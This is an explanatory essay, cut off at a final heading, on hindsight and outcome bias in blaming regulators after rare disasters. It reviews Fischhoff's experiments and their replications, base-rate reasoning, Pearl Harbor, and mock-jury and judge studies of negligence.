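# Hindsight Bias and the Blame of Regulators after Rare Disasters

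## What hindsight bias is and what it means to foresee a disaster

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened than one would have judged it beforehand. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it, in fields including medicine, auditing, politics and sport. It causes particular trouble after a rare disaster, when blame often falls on the regulator, the public body that sets or enforces safety rules for an activity that other people carry out. A court, a commission or the regulator's own staff then reviews what the regulator did. Given what the regulator knew at the time, they have to judge how likely the disaster was and what the regulator should have done about it.

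Answering that question requires an ex ante judgement, based on what was known before the outcome, but the people answering it can only judge ex post, once they know what happened. Roese and Vohs give the example of a malpractice suit in which a physician missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray on which the growth is unmistakable, testifies that the first physician should have seen it. The same thing happens when less is at stake. A voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008 might, after his victory, put the August chance at 80% or more.

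Roese and Vohs distinguish hindsight bias from simply knowing more after an event by what the new knowledge is used for. If an investigator finds a corroded valve in the wreckage of a plant, that is an excellent reason to check every valve of the same type tomorrow, but not yet a reason to think that last year's inspector should have checked this one.

### Three levels of the bias

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. The lowest is distorted memory of one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"), which researchers measure by comparing what people recall with the answer they gave at the time. In three experiments with 500 people in total, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues found that people selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes. When the participants reconstructed a past decision, they mixed what they remembered deciding with what they would decide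 now. In a review of a regulator, a dated memo is therefore better evidence than an interview two years later, whether the person interviewed is an official or a critic.

The middle level is inevitability, the belief that the event was bound to happen, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it ("It had to happen"). A good causal story strengthens this belief. Once someone can explain how the corrosion led to the leak and the leak to the explosion, they find it hard to imagine any other outcome.

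Roese and Vohs put foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") at the top level of hindsight bias, meaning a belief about one's own ability to predict. Courts and inquiries need the word to mean how far a person with the information available at the time could have expected the event. Only this second sense bears on whether a regulator deserves blame, and a strong feeling of having known all along is poor evidence that an event was foreseeable in that sense.

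Inevitability and the feeling of foreseeability can move in opposite directions. In an experiment with 210 people, *Controllability and hindsight components* (2010) found support for the idea that bad outcomes make people more inclined to think the event had to happen and less inclined to think they could have seen it coming. Roese and Vohs add that control matters. People who were in charge of a situation tend to say that they never could have seen it coming, and bystanders tend to say that they just knew. So one would expect an official to come out of a disaster sincerely believing that nobody could have predicted it, and a newspaper reader to believe, just as sincerely, that she did. Neither belief is much use to a review. (The three-level scheme itself rested on rather little data in 2012, as Roese and Vohs acknowledge.)

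### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is a different error, in which people rate the same decision as worse because it ended badly. They can make this error even when they judge every probability correctly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated it by telling people the odds. They asked 20 students to judge a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the man lived, and in another he died. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched pairs of cases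 in the experiment, students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of comparisons, higher after a failure in 9%, and equally in the rest.

The original experiment had a tiny sample of twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people online and found that they judged the quality of decisions partly by their outcomes.

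Baron and Hershey think that outcomes can be evidence of how good a decision was. If the person judging a decision does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision, and a stronger one if the decision maker has a motive to hide what he knew. A regulator whose files would be embarrassing could easily be in this position. The best remedy is to open the files, because the outcome adds much less evidence once people can see what the regulator knew.

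### Signals and noise

Rare disasters are especially hard to foresee because almost every warning of one comes to nothing. The classic account of this problem is *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. She examined how the United States could be so unprepared for the Japanese attack on its fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, even though it had many warnings and its intelligence services could read top-secret Japanese codes.

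Wohlstetter argued that the signals pointing to Hawaii lay among a far larger mass of noise. Analysts had the relevant materials but also "a plethora of irrelevant ones", a phrase reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). Other intelligence suggested that Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines might be the target. Earlier false alarms had also lowered America's guard, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The reports about Siberia are easy to dismiss now that we know where the attack came, but analysts could not rule them out in November 1941. Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who later demonstrated hindsight bias in experiments, writes in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him. He reads it as an analysis of how the bias led people to blame the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, and President Roosevelt.

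Some accounts are harder on the officials. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes a historian who thought the warning was clear and that "alert measures bowed to routine". Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA, emphasizes national stereotypes and wishful thinking. If those were the cause, noise is not much of an excuse. An analyst who dismisses a report because he cannot believe the Japanese capable of such an attack has reasoned badly with the information he had.

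In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) used documents of the period to try to reconstruct the probabilities that an analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division would have reached by reasoning well. They put the chance that the Japanese carriers' next target was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, at 6.2%. It rose to 9.5% after they included the breakdown of talks and reports of new Japanese task forces. Manila Bay in the Philippines stood at 85.5%. From 27 November, the carriers' radios went silent. Naval intelligence took this to mean that the ships were in home waters, but a fleet on its way to surprise Hawaii would also be expected to keep silent, so Blum and Paté-Cornell updated the probabilities for every half day of silence. By 6 December, the day before the attack, the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week had reached only about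 2.5%.

Even so, the best choice in their model was to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was even lower. This was because they had set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of a successful surprise attack. They acknowledge that they found almost no evidence of how the commanders of 1941 weighed these costs, and that the result depends heavily on the values they chose. But if those values are even roughly right, an alert was worth issuing even though the evidence made an attack improbable.

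### A warning sign, worked through

In an imaginary industry, a disaster strikes 1 facility in 10,000 each year. This is the base rate, or how often the event happens among all comparable cases, before considering any particular warning. A certain sign, such as an odd pattern of pressure readings, precedes 90% of disasters and also appears in 5% of safe years. If an inspector sees the sign, how likely is a disaster at that facility this year?

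The easiest way to find out is to count over a million facility-years.

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe year | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

The sign appears 50,085 times and a disaster follows 90 times. The chance of disaster given the sign is therefore about 0.18%, or 1 in 556. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer without the counting:

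P(disaster given sign) = (0.90 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0018

The sign is a good one, because when it appears, the probability of a disaster is 18 times the base rate. But the base rate is so low that a disaster is still unlikely, and 49,995 of the sign's appearances are false alarms.

Suppose the disaster happens and an investigator opens the file of the facility that failed. There is a 90% chance that it contains the odd readings. If she also checks the files of earlier disasters, she finds the same readings in 90% of them and writes that the regulator had a sign that precedes nearly every disaster. That is true, but she has looked only at facilities that had disasters, which are the top row of the table. The 49,995 false alarms are in the files of facilities where nothing happened, which nobody has a reason to open. Without them, she cannot work out that the chance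 of a disaster given the odd readings was 1 in 556.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed this mistake among their fellow clinicians in 1955. The clinicians tended to treat the share of people with a condition who show a sign as if it were the share of people with the sign who have the condition. Doctors still struggle with this. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses the standard example of breast cancer screening, where 1% of the women have cancer, the test catches 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has only about a 7.8% chance of cancer, even though the base rate is a hundred times higher than in the invented industry.

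The availability heuristic, judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, makes matters worse. People recall a disaster that filled the news for a month far more easily than a year in which a plant had odd pressure readings but no accident.

None of this automatically excuses a regulator, because signs can add up. If two independent signs of this quality appear at the same facility, the chance of disaster rises to about 3%, and with three it is about 37%, which is too high to dismiss. But the signs must be independent, and three memos from the same worried engineer are little more evidence than one. They must also be signs that somebody would have picked out beforehand. If inspectors record 20 unrelated kinds of oddity, each of which appears in 5% of safe years, about 64% of safe facilities will show at least one in any given year, so an investigator who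 looks for a warning sign after a disaster will usually find one.

What the regulator should have done depends on the costs as well as the 1 in 556 chance of disaster. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 billion and a precaution would certainly prevent it. The expected loss once the sign appears is then about $1.8 million. An extra inspection for $100,000 is well worth the money, and a regulator who skipped it deserves criticism even though the disaster was very unlikely. Closing the plant for a year at a cost of $50 million is not worth it, and a regulator who declined to order the closure made the right decision, even if the plant then blew up.

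The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, rejects the idea that raising one's estimate afterwards is a mistake. He imagines a juror who must judge how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway. She cannot be sure that she has read the earlier evidence correctly. If a train did derail, she has some reason to think that any error in her estimate made it too low. This seems right, and with rare events the effect can be large. The base rate was given in the invented industry, but real investigators have to guess at it. An investigator who thought yearly risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 equally likely should, after a disaster, be 99% confident in the higher figure.

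However, she has mainly learned about the facility. It is a separate question whether the regulator had evidence for the higher figure or could have got it. The disaster is some evidence about that too, as Hedden would insist, but the records from before it are much better evidence.

### Four questions for a real case

Real cases do not come with a table of a million facility-years. A reviewer can still ask four questions of each one.

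1. What did the regulator know? The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, set itself a sensible standard here: what people "then could reasonably have known or done". "Could have known" matters, because a regulator may be ignorant through its own failure to look.

2. How many similar warnings came to nothing? Richard Clarke, who chaired the US government's Counterterrorism Security Group before the attacks, told the Commission that warnings of terrorist threats ran to tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands. Often nobody has kept count. In that case "the warning was clear" is a guess, and so is "it was lost in the noise".

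3. What precaution was available, and at what cost? The cost includes what the precaution would have done in all the places where the warning was false.

4. What did people say afterwards, and does it match the record from before? *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot passages in the news that bias a reader, has a usable rule for this. A text shows hindsight bias if it claims that "anyone could have seen this coming", or if it picks out the early warnings and leaves out the uncertainty around them. A text that reports that analysts were divided, and that the critics turned out to be right, does not.

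## Fischhoff's experiments on knowing the outcome

For his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. He gave two groups the same facts and told only one group what happened next. An inquiry into a real disaster can't measure this effect directly, because nobody can repeat it with investigators who haven't heard about the disaster. Fischhoff described three such experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

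### The three experiments

In the first experiment, students read a passage of roughly 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited them. The British commanders knew only how to fight in the plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes and asked the students how probable each had been, given the passage. The four probabilities had to add up to 100%.

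One group read only the passage. For each of the other four groups, Fischhoff added a last sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what really happened. Three of these groups therefore read a false ending without knowing it. Each group had 20 students, and the table gives their average answers.

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
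| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who read that the Gurkhas had won also rated a Gurkha victory as more probable, by 17 points, even though the British had won. The effect therefore does not depend on the reported outcome being true.

Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with the case histories of two psychotherapy patients. In all, 367 students filled in 547 questionnaires, which gave him 24 comparisons between students who had read that an outcome happened and students who had read no ending. In all 24, the students who had read the outcome gave it a higher probability than the others did. The differences ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending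 gave it a probability of 100%.

Students who read that an outcome had happened gave it, on average, roughly twice the odds given by students who read no ending, and the increase was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. This is weak evidence about rare disasters, because even the least likely outcome in the experiment started at 6.3%, far above 1 in 10,000. Chance also produces some of this pattern when groups are so small. If the 20 students who read no ending happen to guess low for an outcome, its starting odds are low and its rise looks large.

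The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. Among Hebrew-speaking students, the fact that British officers were slow to learn caution scored 4.28 when no outcome was given, 5.78 after a British victory and 4.11 after a Gurkha one. The remark that the campaign had not been glorious scored 4.50 when no outcome was given and 5.89 after a Gurkha victory. These ratings may matter more for inquiries than the probabilities do, because investigators seldom write down a percentage but always have to choose which memos to quote. The ratings suggest that they would choose different memos if the outcome had been different.

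In the second experiment, 80 students at the University of the Negev in Beersheba read the same stories, all with endings. Fischhoff asked them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". In 13 of 16 comparisons they still gave the outcome a higher probability than the students who had read no ending, and the average difference of 9.2 points was not significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In one of the psychotherapy cases, students who did not know the true outcome gave it a probability of 34.4%, while students who were trying to ignore it gave it 52.8%.

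The third experiment comes closest to the work of a reviewer. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess what students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Students who had been told an ending guessed higher probabilities for it than those who had not in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 percentage points on average. Students given no ending guessed that others would put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 24.5%, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won guessed 42.6%. The students who had been told an ending seem to have based their guesses about others on a mistaken idea of what they would have thought without it.

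The participants were students who had half an hour and a paragraph of text, and none of the stories described a disaster. Reviewers in an inquiry have months and thousands of pages of evidence. The additional evidence could correct a reviewer's first impression or give her more material from which to build a story, and the experiments do not show which.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied real predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving an event a higher probability than they actually had if they believed it had happened, and a lower one if they believed it had not.

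### Replications and the size of the effect

Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 73% of people who know the outcome give a higher figure than the average person who does not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the share was slightly over 70%.

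Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment very closely with 890 people. Their average effect was d = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also repeated a 1977 experiment in which Slovic and Fischhoff had asked people about the results of scientific studies. FORRT records a d of 0.40 for that replication, which had 608 people.

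In *A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis until it gives the desired answer. When they pooled all their comparisons, they got a d of 0.12, which corresponds to about 55% instead of 73%. They report an interval of 0.07 to 0.37, but its midpoint is 0.22, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. If a minus sign is missing before the 0.07, the result is compatible with no effect.

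FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. But Pinto's title and main finding are almost the same as those of Seda and colleagues, and both projects added a test of whether symptoms of depression affect the bias. They may be two reports of one project, so it is safer to count them as one failed replication.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, put the typical effect between these extremes. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. They called this small, and suggested that "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, can produce an unusually large effect. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found a d of 0.39. Their figure leaves out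 results for which no effect size was available. Researchers who find no effect often do not report its size, so the true average could be somewhat lower.

The size of the sample probably does not explain the Brazilian study's failure to find the effect. If Seda and colleagues divided their 431 people evenly into five groups, as Fischhoff did in his first experiment, a comparison between two groups would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60 and about a 72% chance of detecting a typical effect of 0.39. Missing it once could easily be chance, but missing it in every comparison suggests that the effect in this sample was much smaller than the one Chen and colleagues found. The translation may have changed something, or the participants may have read less carefully and skimmed past the sentence that reveals the ending, but the result does not show which. The result also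 does not count against the studies in which people misremember their own predictions, because Seda and colleagues did not test memory.

Other evidence suggests that hindsight bias is less universal than psychologists used to think. If scientists were prone to it in their own work, those who register their predictions in advance should find their results less expected than other scientists do. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference among 351 conference poster presenters and found a correlation of −0.01 between registering predictions and finding the results expected. Blank and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The test is weak because the presenters chose whether to register and reported for themselves how expected their results felt. In *Fifty Years of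 Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff says that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings.

The effect averages 0.35 to 0.40 and sometimes almost vanishes, which is compatible with both views. It is large enough that anyone judging a regulator after a disaster should worry about it. But nobody can correct a particular critic's estimate of how foreseeable the disaster was by subtracting ten points for hindsight.

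### Updated knowledge

According to Blank, Musch and Pohl's *On Being Wise After the Event* (2007), no single theory explains every form of hindsight bias. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) proposed one explanation, that the bias is a by-product of learning. Suppose a woman guesses that Spain has 60 million inhabitants and then learns that it has about 48 million. A week later, someone asks what she guessed. She has forgotten the number, so she estimates the population again and assumes she said something similar the first time. Because she now knows more about Spain, her new estimate is 53 million, and she remembers her guess as closer to the truth than it was.

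If this is right, people should misremember their guesses even if they never learn the correct answer, as long as they learn something else that changes how they would estimate it. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) found this effect in *Towards Theory Integration*. Barbara Kreis explains the design in her dissertation, *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (2025). People first estimated the populations of a list of countries. One group then saw the correct figures, another saw the populations of different countries, and a third saw the correct figures for the original list labeled as something irrelevant, such as film budgets. Everyone then tried to recall their first estimates and estimated the populations of some new countries.

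In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, a study of 292 people, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) found that those who saw the correct populations remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been. So did those who saw only the populations of other countries. Both groups also became better at estimating the populations of new countries. Seeing the correct numbers presented as film budgets had neither effect, so people were not simply drifting towards the last number they had seen. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, found the same pattern among 300 people who estimated the sugar content of foods, which most people know more about than the populations of countries. In that study, the irrelevant numbers were presented as the longitudes of European cities.

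These experiments involve quantities, not the risk of an accident, so applying them to regulators takes some guesswork. Suppose an engineer has spent the two years since an explosion learning about corrosion. She would probably find it hard to say how dangerous a corroded valve would have looked to her before the explosion. She would probably have the same trouble with a valve at another plant, even if she did not know whether it had failed, because hiding the outcome would not remove what she has learned.

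Updating cannot be the whole explanation, because in both the population and the sugar experiments, recalled estimates moved towards the truth less than estimates of new items did. If people had estimated afresh, the two should have moved about equally. Kreis suggests that people also think about how accurate they were likely to have been. Some may just remember part of their original answer.

### Causal stories and surprise

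The students in Fischhoff's experiments had no earlier guess to misremember. Psychologists usually explain their answers as the result of a search for a causal story. A student reads that the Gurkhas won, looks for the reason, and finds brave soldiers, mountains and an enemy trained for the plains. The story comes together easily, and Roese and Vohs explain that people can mistake this ease for a sign that the outcome was likely all along.

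Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. The relevance ratings fit this explanation, since students gave more weight to the facts that led to the ending they had read. Students who knew an ending also drew more on outside knowledge in the first experiment and gave more reasons for their answers in the third.

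A shocking event sometimes protects people from hindsight bias, perhaps because they remember being shocked. In 1990 Mazursky and Ofir reported cases in which the bias was reversed, and people who knew a surprising outcome gave it a lower prior probability than people who did not know it. Other experiments found that surprise made the bias stronger. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe the effects as "quite complex" and credit Müller and Stahlberg with bringing the conflicting results into one model.

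Whether people managed to explain the event may account for the conflict. An expected outcome needs little explanation, but people look for the cause of a surprising one. If they find a convincing cause, an outcome that had seemed improbable now seems natural, and their estimate of its earlier probability has a lot of room to rise. If they find none, they take their surprise as evidence that they could not have foreseen the event, and their estimate may fall below what they would have said beforehand.

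A disaster can go through both stages. On the day a plant explodes, nobody knows why, and people who thought it safe are likely to call the explosion unthinkable. Eight months later, investigators publish a report tracing it to a corroded valve and a postponed inspection. If the theory is right, many more people will then think that the regulator should have foreseen the explosion. The report may well contain new evidence of what the regulator knew, which would be a good reason to change one's mind, but the theory predicts the same change when the report only explains how the valve failed.

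### When the shift is reasonable

Fischhoff saw that raising one's estimate after the event is not always a mistake. He imagined a judge who has seen four wars exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win a fifth such war, they have won three out of five, or 60%, so the judge has good reason to go above 50%. Fischhoff doubted that people usually change their judgements for such a good reason, but in 1975 he based this doubt mainly on the remarks of historians and other observers rather than on a measurement of how large a change would have been justified.

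Hedden thinks that a change is justified surprisingly often. He points out that reviewers can misread the evidence, as his juror could, and that they rarely have all of it. Someone who has worked on a railway for years has seen and heard things that no briefing conveys, and a derailment is a clue to what those things were. To illustrate the risk of misreading, he describes someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the analyst then learns that an exposed person got the cancer, he should be almost certain that the first version was right.

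The same reasoning works for a disaster. Suppose that a reviewer reads a regulator's file and thinks it equally likely that the evidence in it supported a 2% risk or a 20% risk. Her estimate of the earlier risk is the average, 11%. Then she learns that the disaster happened. This was ten times as likely if the 20% reading is correct, so that reading now has a probability of

(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

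and her estimate of the earlier risk becomes

(0.91 × 20%) + (0.09 × 2%) ≈ 18%.

The reviewer has raised her estimate from 11% to 18% without making an error. In general, the justified rise equals the variance of the possible readings (the average squared distance from their mean) divided by their mean, which here is 0.0081 ÷ 0.11, or about 7 percentage points. If she has the full file and knows that it supported a risk of 11%, the variance is zero and she has no reason to raise her estimate. If she is unsure only whether it supported 10% or 12%, the disaster should raise her estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

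By this standard, many of Fischhoff's students may have been reasonable. With four outcomes, the average starting probability was 25%, and it rose by 10.8 points. A student could justify such a rise if she thought it equally likely that the passage supported 9% or 41%. That is a lot of doubt, but not absurd after reading 150 words about a war she had never heard of. The largest rise, from 33.8% to 57.2% for a British victory, would require her to hesitate between about 6% and 62%, which is harder to believe. (These are averages over whole groups, so they cannot show whether any particular student overreacted.)

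Hedden accepts that people can shift too far, or shift for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. He also considers the objection that a perfect reasoner would know exactly what the evidence supports and would therefore never shift. He replies with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then learns that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticeable mistakes in 99% of people. Her proof is correct, but she would be unreasonable to be certain of it. Likewise, a reviewer with the full file should keep some doubt about her reading of it.

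The second experiment is harder to defend in this way, because Fischhoff asked those students what they themselves would have answered. The philosopher Kevin Dorst extends Hedden's argument to such questions in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*. He argues that people are seldom sure how confident they were about something, and that if they trust their own judgement, they should expect to have been more confident of things that turned out to be true. The shift would be irrational, he says, if a person knew exactly what her earlier probability was or had no trust in her earlier judgement. He also cites some evidence that the bias shrinks or disappears when people have clear objective probabilities, as one would expect if uncertainty about the earlier estimate caused it. But he does not claim that people shift by the right amount.

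Blame depends largely on who was uncertain. The reviewer may hesitate between 2% and 20% because she is new to the subject, while any competent official would have read the file correctly. If so, the disaster is some evidence that competent officials would have seen a 20% risk and that this official missed it. But if the best experts of the time would also have hesitated between 2% and 20%, the reasonable estimate on the day was 11%. Even if the reviewer now believes that one reading was better, the official had no way of knowing that, and his decision should still be judged against 11%.

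## The flooded-city experiment and judgements of negligence

Negligence law requires courts to judge a risk as it looked before anyone knew the outcome. Most of Fischhoff's students failed to do this even when they tried. An American plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. Whether the defendant breached that duty depends on what he knew, or should have known, before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people can apply this standard to a city that decided against a precaution and then flooded.

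### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. He called the probability of the accident P, the loss it would cause L, and the burden of the precaution, meaning its cost, B. The defendant is negligent if he left out a precaution for which

B < P × L.

In Kamin and Rachlinski's story, the precaution costs $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The city is therefore negligent for skipping the precaution only if the chance of a flood in a given year is above $100,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 10%. At a risk of 5%, the expected loss is $50,000 a year and skipping the precaution is reasonable, but at 15% the expected loss is $150,000 and skipping it is negligent. If the risk was 5%, a juror who raises their estimate of it to 15% after hearing about the flood will wrongly find the city negligent.

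Hindsight bias is most dangerous in close cases, because it does harm only when it pushes the estimated risk across the threshold. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. A juror who doubled the odds in this case would wrongly find the city negligent if the real risk was between about 5.3% and 10%. He would still clear the city if the risk was 1%, and at 20% it was negligent anyway. In the imaginary industry with the odd pressure readings, doubling the odds would change neither verdict, because the risk was far above the threshold for the inspection (0.01%) and far below the one for closing the plant (5%).

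### The experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski randomly assigned 76 Stanford undergraduates to three groups and played each group a half-hour tape with slides. One group heard a planning committee in Duluth discuss the city's new drawbridge. The city employed an operator while boats were using the river, and the committee had to decide whether to pay for one in winter as well, to raise the bridge if ice or debris piled up beneath it. The other two groups heard a civil trial in which a bakery owner sued the city, which had decided against a winter operator. An early thaw in March had swelled the river, a loose barge had jammed under the bridge, and the water had backed up and flooded the bakery.

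The same six witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both settings. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. An engineer on the city's disaster commission presented a memo warning that ice or debris could cause a flood and suggesting a winter operator, and the commission's own chairman dismissed the engineer as overzealous. The dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years but could not say when. This is much like the file of a real regulator, with a written warning, a superior who discounted it and a patchy record. It leans slightly towards the city, because even if every year of dangerous water had also brought a jam, the risk would have been 5 in 60, or 8.3%. (Ice might also have dammed the river in a year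 without high water, so this is not a firm ceiling.)

All three groups learned the 10% rule, and the judge told both trial groups to use only the information available when the city made its decision. He also warned one trial group that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked its members to think of ways events might have gone differently.

| Group | Wanted the operator, or found the city negligent |
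|---|---|
| Committee hearing, no flood yet | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial after the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The often-quoted figure of 57% combines the two trial groups. The gap of 33 percentage points between them and the committee is large, but with so few students the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 points. The evidence that warnings are useless is weaker, because if the warning had changed the mind of one juror in five, an experiment of this size would probably have failed to detect this.

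The students' probability estimates changed much less than their verdicts. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report combine to about 9% before the flood and 13% after it, a small rise that crosses the 10% line. Many students answered 5% or 15%. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some may have decided first whether the city was liable and then picked a number to match.

By Hedden's standard, the average rise was reasonable. A juror who thinks the risk was equally likely to be 3% or 15% should raise her estimate from 9% to 13% when she learns of the flood. But the committee had the same testimony and the same doubts about it when it made its decision, so if 9% was a fair estimate then, she should still find for the city.

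The groups may also have disagreed because a trial prompts people to assign blame, while a committee hearing prompts them to consider the budget. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the risk of anything that has not happened yet. The experiment cannot show which group judged the risk more accurately. The jurors decided alone and without instructions on the burden of proof, so a real jury might have been more lenient toward the city.

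### Judges and other professionals

Trained judges, like students, can show hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for hindsight bias and four other errors, and found all five. In the hindsight test, the judges read about a prisoner who had sued over negligent medical care. A district court had dismissed the suit and, because he had brought similar claims before, ordered him to get permission before filing any more. He appealed against the order. Each judge read one of three outcomes of the appeal, then chose the ruling that had been most likely on the facts. The table combines figures for each group from *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007).

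| Ruling on appeal | Chosen as most likely by judges who read that it happened | Chosen by judges who read another ending |
|---|---|---|
| Order upheld | 81.5% | 34.2% |
| Order thrown out | 51.9% | 16.2% |
| Case returned for a milder penalty | 38.6% | 13.9% |

These gaps overstate the effect because every judge had read an ending. An appeals court is also an authority on the law, so a judge who learns that it upheld the order has good reason to think the law favoured the order. A flood is much weaker evidence of what a city should have expected.

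Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) studied negligence itself in an experiment with 84 German judges, which Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes. The judges were 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience. Each judge read a criminal case either with or without the harm that followed. Those who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often. However, the two groups did not differ significantly when asked whether harm of any kind had been foreseeable. This may be because judges who knew the outcome were thinking of that particular harm, while the others had to guess what the question meant.

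Oeberst and Goeckenjan don't expect careful thought to remove hindsight bias. If the bias comes from searching for a causal story, a judge who works hard to understand why an accident happened may end up more biased than one who doesn't.

Other studies have found judges less affected. Guthrie notes that Kip Viscusi found little hindsight bias among judges at a law and economics conference. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability*, cite a 1998 study in which judges were less biased than mock jurors. They also cite a 2005 study in which judges managed to ignore what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had good grounds for it.

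Strohmaier and colleagues ran two much larger experiments, with 1,729 insolvency specialists in total. Just over half were lawyers, and most of the specialists investigate or rule on the liability of company directors as part of their work. In the first experiment, participants read about a new chief executive's risky plan to rescue a failing company, and half also read that the company went bankrupt. Even after being told to ignore the bankruptcy, those who knew of it put its earlier probability at 52%, compared with 48% among the others, which is only a small difference (d = 0.20). The effect on their rating of the plan itself was much larger, at 1.4 points worse on an 11-point scale (d ≈ 0.66), and they also held the chief executive more responsible.

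### Why bad outcomes attract blame

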